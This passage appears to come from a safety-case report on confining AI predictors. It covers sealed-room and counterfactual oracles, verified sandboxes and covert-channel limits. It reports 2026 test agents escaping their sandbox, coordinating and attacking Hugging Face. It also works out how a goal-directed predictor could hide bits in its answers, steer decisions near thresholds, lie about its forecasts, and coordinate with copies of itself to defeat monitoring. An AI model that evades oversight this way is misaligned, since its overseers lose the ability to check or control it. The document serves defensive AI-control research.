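*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) makes the most thorough attempt to include the user in the isolation. Its design, BoMAI, is a boxed agent that seeks reward, rather than a predictor. A human operator sits with the computer in a sealed room. The system prints text on a screen, and the operator replies with text and a reward between 0 and 1. When the operator presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step scores 0. The system chooses its text only to maximise reward in the current episode. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, who leaves after the rewards are final, so influencing the outside world cannot increase its reward.

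In the physical room, the operator sits in a glass box surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, another near-vacuum, and another concrete box with a metal cage that blocks radio waves. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and explosives destroy the whole installation. Cohen and colleagues think a nation or a large company could afford this, and they consider the operator's job much less dangerous than coal mining.

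The order of events isn't enough for a proof, because the system has to learn how its rewards arise and might learn it wrongly. It could come to believe that its reward is whatever a certain memory cell in the computer contains, rather than what the operator typed. Both beliefs fit all the evidence until someone alters the cell. If the system held the wrong one, it would have a reason to persuade the operator to have someone alter the cell later.

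Cohen and colleagues deal with this by penalising memory. Each candidate model of the world gets a starting weight proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the number of memory cells the model uses during an episode and β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.1, a model that uses three more cells than another starts with a thousandth of the weight. A model in which outside events affect the current reward has to track those events during the episode, which should take more memory than treating the outside world as frozen until the door opens.

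They prove that, as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that the system will eventually plan only with models in which its actions cannot raise its reward by way of the outside world. The proof needs several assumptions:

- The true description of the environment is among the models that the system considers. This makes the set of models so large that nobody could run the algorithm.
- Every sufficiently accurate model of the dangerous kind uses more memory than the true one. The supporting evidence is a comparison of ten simple simulated environments, mostly control tasks, in which successful programs tended to use larger networks when the environment was larger. Cohen and colleagues call it preliminary.
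- Nobody has tampered with the computer.
- The room lets no information out while the door is closed.

The theorem is also limited because it shows that the system eventually becomes safe, but not by when. Cohen and colleagues have only informal arguments about the time before that.

Even if every assumption held, most of the design would belong to the no-goals leg. The closing door removes the incentive to influence the world only if the system cares solely about reward in the current episode. A predictor that had the goal of keeping a compound off the market would still have it when the door opened, and the operator would still walk out with its answer. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the operator can become the system's agent outside, "knowingly or unknowingly". The control leg can use the sealed room and the rule that nothing happens in the world until a session is over, which gives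 people time to check an answer before anyone uses it.

### Supposedly isolated agents in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks in sandboxes that were supposed to keep them off the internet and, in most cases, apart from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents communicated through an internal service for installing software. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, nobody had designed that service to keep its users apart.

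OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the company had tested and validated the sandbox, but that the agents exploited unknown flaws in the software service that the sandbox could reach. The isolation failed because it relied on a trusted service next to the sandbox to keep the agents in. Jason Keirstead, an executive at the security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents didn't need that access. An inspector should ask whether the predictor needs each of its connections, since a service that it cannot reach doesn't need to be trustworthy.

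OpenAI also had warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the internet without permission. In early July, security staff repaired the service after an outage, and testing resumed before the people in charge understood what had happened. A safety case could guard against this with a rule that any unexplained crossing of the boundary suspends the claim of isolation until someone explains it. OpenAI has since added controls meant to ensure that compromising one service is not enough to reach the internet, and it is investing in continuously testing its boundaries with simulated attacks.

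These were agents that could run code, install software and keep trying for days. A predictor that returns one number per question can do none of that, so the incident is weak evidence about how likely a predictor is to escape. It is better evidence about how well a laboratory knows its own network, because the overlooked route would have been there whatever program ran inside. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing.

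### What a proof about the sandbox covers

A machine-checked proof can show that a program meets a written specification for every input in a stated range, whereas tests of a sandbox cover only some inputs. The program that passes on the predictor's answers is a good candidate for such a proof because it is short and its specification is simple. Whatever it receives, it must release either one number between 0 and 1 or nothing.

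Such proofs used to take experts years, and AI is greatly reducing the work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The guarantees apply to particular entry points, to inputs under 64 megabytes, and to a mathematical model of one kind of processor and operating system, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). A week later, Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) presented a proof that covers the behaviour of a complete Linux program on x86, a far more widely used family of processors. Because the proof is about the compiled program, nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it.

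A proof covers only what its specification includes. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is choosing the right specification and model. If the specification for the answer program doesn't cover timing, the program can satisfy it and still leak 4 bits per answer through delays. Likewise, a proof about OpenAI's sandbox would have helped only if its specification had included the software service.

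The best-known verified system is seL4, a small kernel, which is the core of an operating system and keeps programs apart. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what people must still trust, including the hardware, about 340 lines of low-level code on one type of processor, and about 1,200 lines that run at start-up. The proof that secrets do not leak does not cover timing channels. The proofs also assume that devices that can read and write memory directly are either absent or well behaved. This matters a great deal for a predictor, because it runs on graphics processors, which access memory directly. Babcock and colleagues single out the drivers for these processors as a considerable risk, because the drivers are complicated and need low-level access to the hardware. A laboratory could avoid much of this difficulty by running the verified answer program on a separate small computer without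 a graphics processor.

The laboratory must also configure the verified software correctly. Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that not every configuration of seL4 is verified and that the design and start-up of the whole system are key. Even a flawless kernel will connect the predictor to a laboratory robot if someone configures it to do so.

### What isolation costs

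An isolated predictor with fixed weights becomes out of date. If its training data end in January, its predictions won't reflect a toxicity result published in March unless someone brings the paper in and includes it in the context of a question. Retraining would bring it up to date but would also produce a new version that the existing safety case doesn't cover. Incoming material also needs screening. Babcock and colleagues would withhold details about the staff and the containment, because a system could use them to plan an escape.

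The loss of tools may be a bigger drawback. A chemist who wants to know whether a compound binds a protein would often run a simulation, but the predictor has to estimate the result from what it learned in training. The laboratory can put a simulation program inside the isolated cluster, but then it must confine and inspect that program as well. Even with the program, isolation can slow people down. If answers come out once an hour, a chemist who needs eight answers, each depending on the one before, waits a full working day.

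Babcock and colleagues sort containment measures by how much they burden developers. Light measures, such as firewalls and ordinary sandboxes, are convenient enough for almost anyone to adopt. Medium measures, such as specialised hardware and constant outside supervision, keep costs within the same order of magnitude. Heavy measures, such as allowing only a few yes-or-no answers, are meant to contain even a superintelligence, but Babcock and colleagues expect that a developer who adopted them in a competitive field would fall behind. Heavy measures limit a predictor's usefulness less than an agent's, because answering questions doesn't require acting on anything.

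Containment may also fail if it becomes so burdensome that a researcher bypasses an essential safeguard. For example, a chemist tired of waiting for the day's answers might plug in a laptop to copy them, which would give data a second way out of the cluster. Inspectors should therefore ask staff which rules get in their way and visit unannounced on a busy day.

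## Limiting the questions and the information in each answer

An isolated predictor can affect the world only through its answers. A laboratory can limit this influence by choosing which questions to ask and by restricting how much information each answer can contain. The choice of questions comes first because some questions let the predictor decide what happens, while others only let it lie.

### Forecasts that bring about what they predict

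A published forecast that a compound will reach clinical trials can attract the money that gets it there. Write f(p) for the probability that the compound reaches trials when the published forecast is p. The forecast is self-consistent if it is still right after people have reacted to it:

f(p) = p

Whether a compound binds a protein doesn't depend on what anyone publishes, so f is constant and only one forecast satisfies the equation. For a question about clinical trials, the equation may have several solutions. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) gives the example of a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. If her investors will read the answer, either 0.1 or 0.9 may prove accurate.

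There may also be no solution, meaning no forecast that stays accurate once someone acts on it. Suppose a company cancels any trial with a forecast risk of serious injury of 0.2 or more, and the risk would be 0.4 if the trial went ahead. Any forecast of 0.2 or more stops the trial, so the risk falls to 0. Any lower forecast lets the trial proceed, so the risk is 0.4.

Bengio and colleagues use the scaffold to handle both cases. The predictor estimates what would happen after each forecast the scaffold might release, and the scaffold chooses among these forecasts by written criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the safer of two self-consistent forecasts. If no forecast is self-consistent, the scaffold can release the one with the smallest gap between p and f(p). In the example of the cancelled trial, that forecast is 0.2, which is just high enough to stop the trial.

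Heitzig would replace the choice with a fixed rule that returns a range. Suppose the compound has a 0.3 chance of reaching trials if the oracle refuses to answer. Announcing 0.3 would raise the chance to 0.38, announcing 0.38 would raise it to about 0.43, and so on until it settles at 0.5. The oracle then reports the range from 0.3 to 0.5. This answer is less precise than a single number, but Heitzig proves that, under a mild assumption about how people react, the rule always leads to such a range and leaves the oracle nothing to select.

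Both methods depend on the predictor to report f honestly. A predictor whose goal was to get the compound dropped could falsely report that only the low forecast would come true, and the scaffold's rule would then select the wrong number. So these methods support the no-goals leg, but the control leg requires something simpler, such as a scaffold that accepts only approved forms of question, whose true answers don't depend on how anyone uses them.

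Rewording a question is often enough to keep the prediction from influencing the outcome. Whether a compound will injure patients in a trial depends on whether the company runs the trial and at what dose, and the prediction could affect both decisions. The laboratory can instead ask whether a given concentration kills half the liver cells in a standard test, which doesn't depend on those decisions. The predictor can still lie about the liver cells, but lying won't change the result, and a test will expose the lie. Under this restriction, the laboratory gives up forecasts about markets, rivals and regulators, which are among the predictions people most want.

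### An oracle that answers as if nobody will read it

Researchers have also tried to make riskier questions safe by changing how they reward the oracle for its answers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and seeks reward, and that at least one possible answer would lead people to release it from confinement. With ordinary rewards, the oracle would give that answer. They look for reward rules under which it would gain nothing by doing so.

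Their counterfactual oracle works as follows. On a small random fraction of questions, nobody sees the answer. An automated system records it, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure. On every other question the oracle gets no reward, and its episode ends before anyone reads what it wrote. The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o)

Here o is the answer, F is the quantity to predict, and I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if not. S is a proper scoring rule, which means the oracle gets the highest expected score by reporting its honest expectation. One such rule is 1 − (F − o)².

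Suppose erasures happen on 1% of questions, and the compound has a 0.3 chance of reaching trials if nobody reads the forecast. Let F be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. An answer of 0.3 then earns an expected reward of 0.01 × 0.79 = 0.0079, while an answer of 0.9 earns 0.01 × 0.43 = 0.0043. Publishing 0.9 might have caused the compound to reach trials, but that doesn't affect the reward, which comes only from cases in which nobody publishes anything. The best answer is the expected value of F given an erasure, which no answer can influence.

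Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, the companies made profits of 25, 24 and so on down to 0. If people did see it, a company made 70% of that profit plus 60% of the profit the network had predicted. The network learned only from forecasts that were erased before anyone saw them. Its error fell to zero on those forecasts but not on published ones.

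The formula shows why. For a company that would make 6 if nobody read the forecast, the trained network predicts 6, and the company then makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true exactly, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network ignores that option, as intended, so its users get an inaccurate forecast. The experiment provides little evidence about manipulation, because a network this simple couldn't have manipulated anyone.

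Heitzig objects that the answer to a counterfactual question describes "the wrong world", because anyone who has read the answer knows that the assumption behind it is false. The objection is strong for investors but has no force for a chemist who asks whether a compound binds, because the result is the same in both worlds.

The design also restricts which questions people can ask. An automated system has to be able to score the answer, so "Will this treatment work?" is useful only if somebody tries the treatment after an erasure. A laboratory that loses an answer to an erasure also can't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle might foresee this and predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes extend the point to two companies whose counterfactual oracles both forecast semiconductor prices. Each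 oracle ignores its own influence but allows for the other's, so self-fulfilling forecasts return.

Questions that ask for text carry a further risk, because an accurate prediction can reproduce manipulative writing. In *Contest* (2019), Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to put to an oracle. One entrant suggested asking a counterfactual oracle to predict the best future posts on an AI safety forum, to get the research early. Another participant asked what would happen if a different AI had written some of those posts to manipulate readers.

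### Questions that keep the same best answer

Some questions are acceptable even though people will act on the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if the same answer scores best whether or not people read it. Suppose a laboratory asks which of compounds A, B and C will attract the most investment by 2030. If nobody reads the answer, A has a 60% chance of coming first and B has a 30% chance. If people read the answer, naming A would raise A's chance to 80%, and naming B would raise B's to 70%. An oracle trying to be right would name A in either case, so the question qualifies.

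A goal-directed predictor that favoured B could still name B and be right 70% of the time. The control leg therefore requires that A remain the most likely winner whichever compound the predictor names, and the investment question does not meet this stricter condition.

The counterfactual oracle has the same weakness, because a reward rule restrains a system only if it has the reward as its goal. Rubi and Johannes explain why training may not produce such a system. Historical data contains no cases in which the oracle's own answer changed the outcome. An oracle trained on that data might learn to predict the real world, including the effects of its answers, or a world in which it gave no answer. Both fit the data equally well, and the difference appears only when people start to act on its answers.

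Training on erasures favours the silent world, but doesn't determine the oracle's goals. Rubi and Johannes compare the oracle to a person who is asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman, and who knows the fight is fictional but may still choose an answer to impress friends. They think the safest oracle would be blind to every effect of its predictions, but they think training is unlikely to produce one by default and know of no way to make it more likely. They are more hopeful that an oracle will care only about the accuracy of its current prediction, and find it at least plausible that many training procedures lead to this without special effort.

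The counterfactual oracle therefore belongs to the no-goals leg, like most of Cohen and colleagues' sealed-room design. Rewards have no effect on a predictor once its weights are fixed. The control leg can still use the erasures, because they give the laboratory a random sample of answers to score before anyone has reacted to them.

### Short lists of permitted answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, must choose each answer from a list that people have judged safe in advance. The shortest useful list is yes and no. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) includes this yes-or-no restriction among the standard proposals for controlling oracles.

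Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest building longer lists by estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones. They measure length in bits, where one bit is a choice between two possibilities. If every message of up to 5 bits is safe, the oracle can choose among 2⁵ = 32 answers. Choosing among 1,024 compounds takes 10 bits, and splitting the choice into two 5-bit answers may not be safe, because answers that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Nobody has a good way to estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message. Reading every entry on the list is more reliable, but it limits the list to as many entries as people are willing to read.

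Unlike the reward rule, the list works whatever goals the predictor has, because ordinary code discards any output that isn't on it. The predictor can still choose the wrong entry, so the list guarantees only that a single answer does no more harm than the worst entry would. If the entries are four compounds to test next, the worst one wastes a test. But a list of four doses to give a patient may include a lethal one, and then the list is no safer than letting the predictor choose any dose.

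Even a short answer can be hard to judge afterwards. A foundation that funds only the research project the oracle recommends never learns how the others would have done. Armstrong proposes funding a second project chosen at random and rewarding the oracle if its own choice does better after a year. The reward matters only for an oracle that wants it, but the comparison is useful either way, because over many rounds it will reveal a predictor whose recommendations do no better than random ones. The drawback is that the foundation has to fund twice as many projects.

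### How much a number can hide

A list limits what an answer can convey openly, but the answer may also have a hidden channel, which carries information beyond what its readers take it to mean. The receiver might be another copy of the predictor, a later version trained on old answers, or a person who knows the code.

Information theory gives a simple upper limit. If a checker can't tell k possible answers from the honest one, the predictor can choose freely among them, and the hidden capacity of the answer is

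log₂ k bits

A probability with two decimals can take 101 values, from 0.00 to 1.00. If nobody checks the answer, the predictor can use it to convey up to log₂ 101 ≈ 6.7 bits of its choosing. Suppose the honest answer is 0.64, and a toxicologist who checks it would accept anything from 0.62 to 0.66. Five values pass, so the predictor can still convey up to log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits. Over 1,000 such answers, that is about 2,300 bits, or 290 characters of text at 8 bits each.

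Extra decimals make this worse. With six decimals, 40,001 values lie between 0.62 and 0.66, and the free capacity rises to 15.3 bits. Each added digit gives the predictor another 3.3 bits without helping the toxicologist, since no toxicologist can tell whether 0.640000 is better than 0.640001. Better checking would reduce the free capacity, which would fall to 1.6 bits if the toxicologist could narrow the acceptable range to three values.

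The same freedom lets a predictor steer decisions even if nobody is secretly receiving its signals. If the laboratory tests every compound that scores 0.65 or more, the predictor can get a compound tested by raising its score from 0.64 to 0.65. That uses a single bit, and whether it matters depends on the compound. So the capacity figure measures how much the predictor could signal, not how much harm it could do. A laboratory that worries about steering should check which of its decisions could change within the range of answers that its checkers accept.

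A page of explanation gives the predictor far more choice than the number does. Suppose the page contains 100 places where either of two wordings would sound natural. That gives 2¹⁰⁰ versions with the same meaning, or 100 bits, which is more than 40 times the free capacity of the number. The predictor can also choose which content to include. If ten findings bear on a compound's toxicity and the page has space for four, there are 210 possible selections, which adds 7.7 bits. A checker could confirm all four findings without noticing that the other six supported the opposite conclusion.

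### What official guidance on covert channels offers

Governments faced a similar problem when they let untrusted programs handle classified files. A covert channel is a way for a program to pass on information in violation of the system's security policy. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), written for the US National Computer Security Center, describes how to find such channels and estimate their capacity. The guide's options for handling a channel are to remove it, reduce its capacity or record its use to deter people from exploiting it. The capacity estimate should be pessimistic, assuming that the channel has no noise and that only the sender and receiver are running. For a predictor, the equivalent is to assume that the receiver knows how messages are encoded and that the checker is no better at detecting them than tests have shown.

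*A Guideline on Covert Channels*, part of the US Defense Department's criteria for secure computers, classes a leak of more than 100 bits per second as high, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that rate. Less than 1 bit per second is acceptable in most settings, but a system should, where possible, be able to audit any channel that may exceed 1 bit in ten seconds. A predictor that gives 1,000 answers a day with 2.3 free bits each would leak about 0.03 bits per second, which is below all these limits.

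These limits suit a program that leaks files, where a slow leak takes years to reveal much. They don't transfer to predictors, because a predictor can do serious harm with one bit if that bit sends a toxic compound into a trial. The procedure transfers better, since it requires the laboratory to list and quantify every element of an answer that the predictor controls.

Gligor leaves out channels that only trusted administrators could exploit, because administrators have easier ways to leak secrets. Similarly, if readers trust a predictor, it has little need for a hidden code to mislead them, because it can just give them a false number. Hidden channels deserve the most attention when a second AI system reads the answers or when old answers end up in new training data.

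### Rounding, noise, templates and rewriting

The simplest defence is for the scaffold to round each number before releasing it. Rounding from hundredths to tenths leaves 11 possible values, so the most an answer can carry falls from 6.7 bits to 3.5. The free capacity falls by a larger proportion. Suppose a checker who sees the unrounded number still accepts any of five neighbouring hundredths, which gives the predictor 2.3 bits of free capacity without rounding. In six cases out of ten, all five round to the same tenth, so the predictor's choice among them doesn't change the released number. In the other four, they round to two different tenths, and choosing between those gives the predictor 1 bit. Rounding therefore reduces the free capacity to an average of 0.4 bits.

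Rounding to one decimal place lets the predictor influence fewer answers, but it makes each remaining change larger and more conspicuous. An honest score of 0.64 should be published as 0.6, but if the predictor raises it slightly to 0.65, the published score is 0.7. The chemist should therefore treat a rounded score next to a decision threshold with some suspicion.

Adding random noise instead makes the message harder to read. Suppose the scaffold shifts each answer by −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0.01 or 0.02 with equal probability. The predictor's best code then uses only the two ends of its acceptable range, and a receiver can tell them apart four times out of five. The capacity falls from 2.3 bits to 0.8. The noise must come from a source the predictor can't foresee. The scaffold should also reuse the same shift when someone repeats a question, because otherwise the user could recover the original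 answer by averaging.

Gligor gives an example in which adding noise has almost no downside. Many operating systems number their running programs consecutively, so one program can signal to another by starting or not starting new ones. Assigning the numbers at random almost eliminates the channel, and honest users don't notice because the numbers mean nothing to them. But adding noise to a predictor's probabilities makes them less accurate. It also doesn't remove bias. If a predictor lowers each of 1,000 scores by 0.02, it lowers their average by 0.02 whether or not noise is added.

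Fixed templates are the natural way to limit the information in explanations. The laboratory might allow the predictor to cite at most three reasons from a list of 20, which the scaffold prints in alphabetical order. The predictor can then convey information only through its choice of reasons, not through wording. There are 1,351 combinations, so an explanation carries at most 10.4 bits. The reasons it cites may still be false. A template also can't express a reason that nobody thought to list, which may defeat the purpose for a chemist who consults the predictor for new ideas.

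Rewriting keeps more of the content. Another system rewrites the explanation in its own words, so the predictor no longer controls the phrasing. If the rewriter sees the original sentences, it may follow them closely enough to reproduce some of their patterns. It is safer to reduce the explanation to a list of claims first and give the rewriter only that list, so that it never sees the original wording. A copy of the same predictor makes a poor rewriter, since it may share the original's goals. Even an honest rewriter can introduce errors, for instance by turning "may be toxic" into "is toxic", so someone has to compare the rewritten claims with the originals.

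None of these defences prevents the visible content of an answer from being misleading. If the predictor reports a toxicity of 0.05 when its honest estimate is 0.6, rounding to tenths gives 0.1 and adding noise gives something between 0.03 and 0.07. A template will still show the three most reassuring reasons, and a rewriter will only change their wording.

### What rounding costs in accuracy

The best evidence on the price of rounding comes from human forecasters. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, analysed 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 geopolitical questions in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. They divided the probability scale into levels, moved each forecast to the midpoint of its level, and measured how much the Brier score rose. For yes-or-no events, this score is the average squared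 difference between the forecast and the outcome, so a higher score is worse. The average increases were:

| Forecasters | 2 equal levels | 3 equal levels | 7 equal levels | 7 unequal levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31.4% | 11.8% | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| Untrained individuals | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Trained groups | 48.6% | 17.8% | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| Superforecasters (top 2%) | 562.0% | 236.1% | 40.4% | 6.1% |

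Rounding reduces the accuracy of good forecasters the most, which is a problem for any plan to round the answers of a very good predictor. A few questions on which the superforecasters were almost perfect inflate their average increase in error, but the median increase from rounding to two levels was still 142%.

Coarse levels hurt superforecasters badly because they make many confident forecasts and are usually right. If a forecaster's probabilities are well calibrated, changing a forecast from p to q raises the expected squared error by (p − q)². With two levels, forecasts of 0.01 and 0.30 both become 0.25, which raises the error by 0.0576 for the first and only 0.0025 for the second. With seven equal levels, superforecasters' forecasts near 0 or 1 lost 86% on average, and those near 0.5 lost 2%.

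The last column of the table uses the scale that the US Director of National Intelligence adopted in 2015, which has narrow levels at the ends and wider ones further in. This scale also has seven levels, so an answer can still carry at most log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 bits, but the superforecasters' average loss falls from 40.4% to 6.1%. A laboratory that wants to limit capacity should therefore choose its permitted values carefully before it considers allowing more of them.

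Friedman and colleagues also estimated how many equal levels people could use before further detail stopped helping. The average was 11.3 for superforecasters and 6.1 per question across all forecasters. Rounding to tenths gives 11 values, so it should make a predictor of superforecaster quality only slightly less accurate. If its answers are calibrated and spread evenly over the scale, rounding hundredths to tenths adds about 0.0009 to the expected squared error, and the noise described above adds 0.0002. Both increases are small compared with the forecasters' average score of 0.153.

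The comparison has limits because the forecasters were people who made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed. About three quarters of the forecasts were already multiples of 0.05, so there was often little detail to lose. A predictor that has learned from millions of measurements may be able to use many more levels than a superforecaster.

The Brier score also penalizes errors in small probabilities of great harm too lightly. Rounding a 0.01 risk of liver failure to 0.0 raises the expected squared error by only 0.0001, but in a trial with 1,000 patients it leaves out ten expected cases. For toxicity, the laboratory might permit values such as 0.001, 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, with steps that widen towards the middle of the scale. Finer steps are harder to check. Distinguishing a risk of 0.003 from one of 0.01 takes hundreds of tests, so a predictor could choose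 between them with little risk of detection.

The laboratory can avoid part of this trade-off by releasing only the information a decision requires. If the chemist uses a score only to decide whether to test a compound, the scaffold can compare the score with the chemist's threshold and release a yes or a no. The answer then carries one bit, and the decision is as good as before. But if 40 compounds get a yes and there is money for only ten tests, the chemist can't tell which ten scored highest.

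## Separating queries and auditing the log

Rounding and short lists limit what a single answer can do, but a laboratory that gets 1,000 answers a day from its predictor also has to consider their combined effect.

### Two safe halves of a dangerous answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke show the problem with two oracles. Suppose again that every message of up to 5 bits is safe, and that people get a 10-bit answer by asking one oracle for the first half and another for the second. Each oracle chooses from 32 harmless messages, but their choices combine into one of 32 × 32 = 1,024 longer messages, which nobody has checked. Ten such oracles could produce about 10¹⁵ combinations.

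The oracles also need a reason to cooperate with each other. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's model, an oracle gets the highest reward if its answers lead people to release it. Suppose the reward is 1 for release, 0.9 for an honest half, and 0 for half of a dangerous message if the other half is missing. Sending the dangerous half then has a higher expected reward only if the oracle is more than 90% sure that the other oracle will send the other half.

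Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is to check the first oracle's answer, reward the oracle, and shut it down before questioning the second. This works only if someone can verify the first answer on its own. A chemist with 1,024 candidate compounds could ask which of 32 chemical families looks best, test a few members of each family, and then ask about the 32 compounds in the best family. Because the test restricts the predictor whatever its goals are, it can be part of the control leg.

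Armstrong and O'Rourke also require that each reward depend only on the next answer, so that an oracle gains nothing by planning across several answers. Like their other reward rules, this one belongs to the part of the approach meant to ensure the predictor has no goals.

### Making the predictor forget

Lampson's first condition for confining a program is that it keeps no memory from one call to the next. A predictor that meets this condition is stateless. Bengio and colleagues (2025) describe each call to Scientist AI as a "fresh instance", so any memory it uses while reading a long question resets before the next question. A stateless predictor can't adapt a plan to events. For example, if it exaggerated a compound's promise on Monday, it would have no record of that on Tuesday.

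To keep queries separate, a laboratory can run each question on a fresh copy of the predictor from the same stored weights. It can remove anything from the context that links one question to another, such as earlier answers, dates, serial numbers and project names. It can also shuffle the order of the day's questions. Shuffling adds protection only if one of the other measures fails, because a predictor without memory can't detect the order. But the laboratory can also use it to test for memory, by running the same batch of questions in two different orders. If the answers differ, some memory has survived.

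The context is the hardest part to clear of clues about earlier queries. Bengio and colleagues warn that a hidden agent could try to rebuild a lasting state from such clues, and they suggest leaving out any reference to the AI itself. But some clues are part of the question. For example, if a chemist asks about doses for a second human trial, the compound must have passed the first, which suggests that earlier answers about it were favourable.

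Users carry information between sessions too. If one copy's explanation mentions that a compound may clump in solution, the chemist may ask the next copy about clumping. An answer that can steer the chemist to any one of eight follow-up questions passes on log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The laboratory can prevent this by making chemists submit all their questions before they see any answers.

### What identical copies can still do

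A predictor can follow a rule without memory. Suppose its weights contain a tendency to underestimate the toxicity of every compound with a certain chemical group. A thousand fresh copies will all apply that rule, and the effect is the same as if they had coordinated. In the example of the two oracles, each copy can infer from its question which half to supply. If the copies have identical weights, each can predict the other's half by working out what it would answer in the other's place.

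Independent agents can also coordinate by choosing whatever stands out, which game theorists call a focal point. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of two agents who must each pick a number from 1 to 100 without communicating. According to *More than Independent* (2026), two copies of one language model give the same answer far more often than two people do, though they agree less on harder targets.

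Whether copies would cooperate depends on what they want. A copy that cared only about its own reward would have to trust the other copy to do its part. Oesterheld describes one possible basis for that trust, superrationality, which holds that an agent should cooperate with a sufficiently similar agent because doing so makes it more likely that the other cooperates too. The forum post *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* argues that this kind of reasoning would defeat both the low-bandwidth and the counterfactual oracle. It would not affect a causal oracle, Rubi and Johannes's term for one that considers only what its own prediction causes and treats everything else as fixed.

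A goal about the outside world makes cooperation between copies much easier. If all the copies have the goal of having a certain compound off the market, each one helps the others by pursuing that goal, so they can cooperate without any unusual theory of decision-making. A safety case should therefore not treat 1,000 fresh copies as 1,000 independent safeguards.

Sending related questions to different models should help more, because one network may lack a rule that another has. But *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (2026) suggests that shared conventions may let separate models coordinate, especially if they interact repeatedly or can access the same material.

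### From one release to a whole deployment

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues call the guardrail's limit on each answer α and the limit on the whole deployment A_safe. An α just above 0.1 would allow 100 answers that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.1. If these increases add up, they total 10, which is enough to raise a one-in-a-million chance of harm to about 2%.

The harms from separate answers may not add up. A hundred answers that repeat the same reassurance probably do little more harm than the first few, while other answers do far more harm together than separately. Suppose a dangerous compound reaches a trial only if the chemists receive two false answers, one about its toxicity and one about the dose. Either answer alone leaves the chance of serious injury at one in a million, but both together raise it to 5%. A guardrail that evaluates each answer alone detects no increase,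 even though the two together raise the log-odds of serious injury by 10.9.

The laboratory could catch this by measuring the effect of each answer given everything it has already released, and assuming that it will release nothing more. Let L_k be the log-odds of harm after k answers. Then

L_n − L_0 = (L_1 − L_0) + (L_2 − L_1) + … + (L_n − L_{n−1})

This sum is exact for a fixed list of questions because the intermediate terms cancel. The first false answer adds nothing and the second adds 10.9, so the guardrail withholds the second. The 2026 paper's guardrail may work differently, because including past questions in its context is optional, and it compares releasing an answer with withholding it while the rule for all other questions stays the same. Bengio and colleagues write that a real deployment must establish how the individual increases combine. They mention dividing A_safe among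 the releases or keeping a running total, but leave the details to future work.

The guardrail is itself a predictor, so giving it the history restores the memory that the laboratory removed. A different model could act as the guardrail, but it would need its own safety case.

The budget for each answer may also be too small to measure. If a laboratory lets 1,000 answers together double the odds of harm, each can add only about 0.0007 to the log-odds. Enforcing that limit would require distinguishing, for example, a risk of 1 in a million from a risk of 1.0007 in a million, and the predictor's ordinary errors would be far larger than that difference.

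A smaller problem is that the calculation can miss some increases in probability. To avoid infinite log-odds, Bengio and colleagues replace probabilities very close to 0 or 1 with a fixed cut-off. If a laboratory set the cut-off at one in 1,000, a rise from one in a million to one in 1,000 would count as no increase.

### Ten thousand errors from one rule

The argument that dangerous predictors are rare depends on serious harm requiring many errors, as in Bengio and colleagues' example of the mental-health chatbot. They multiply the probabilities of 10,000 wrong safety judgements to get 10^−20,000, a figure they offer only as an illustration.

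The multiplication treats the judgements as independent, but the same weights produce all 10,000, even if each runs on a fresh copy. Suppose one accurate predictor in a billion contains a rule that rates replies as safe whenever the user seems vulnerable. Then at least one accurate predictor in a billion makes all 10,000 errors. Requiring more errors doesn't protect against such a rule. If the harm took 100,000 errors, multiplication would give 10^−200,000, but the true fraction would still be at least one in a billion.

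An appendix to the 2026 paper replaces the independence assumption with a geometric argument. It represents a predictor's errors as an arrow with one coordinate for each possible question. Predictors with the same loss have arrows of about the same length that point in different directions. If 10,000 of a million questions matter for the harm and every direction is equally likely, those questions account on average for 1% of the arrow's squared length, and the chance that they account for 2% or more is below 10^−850.

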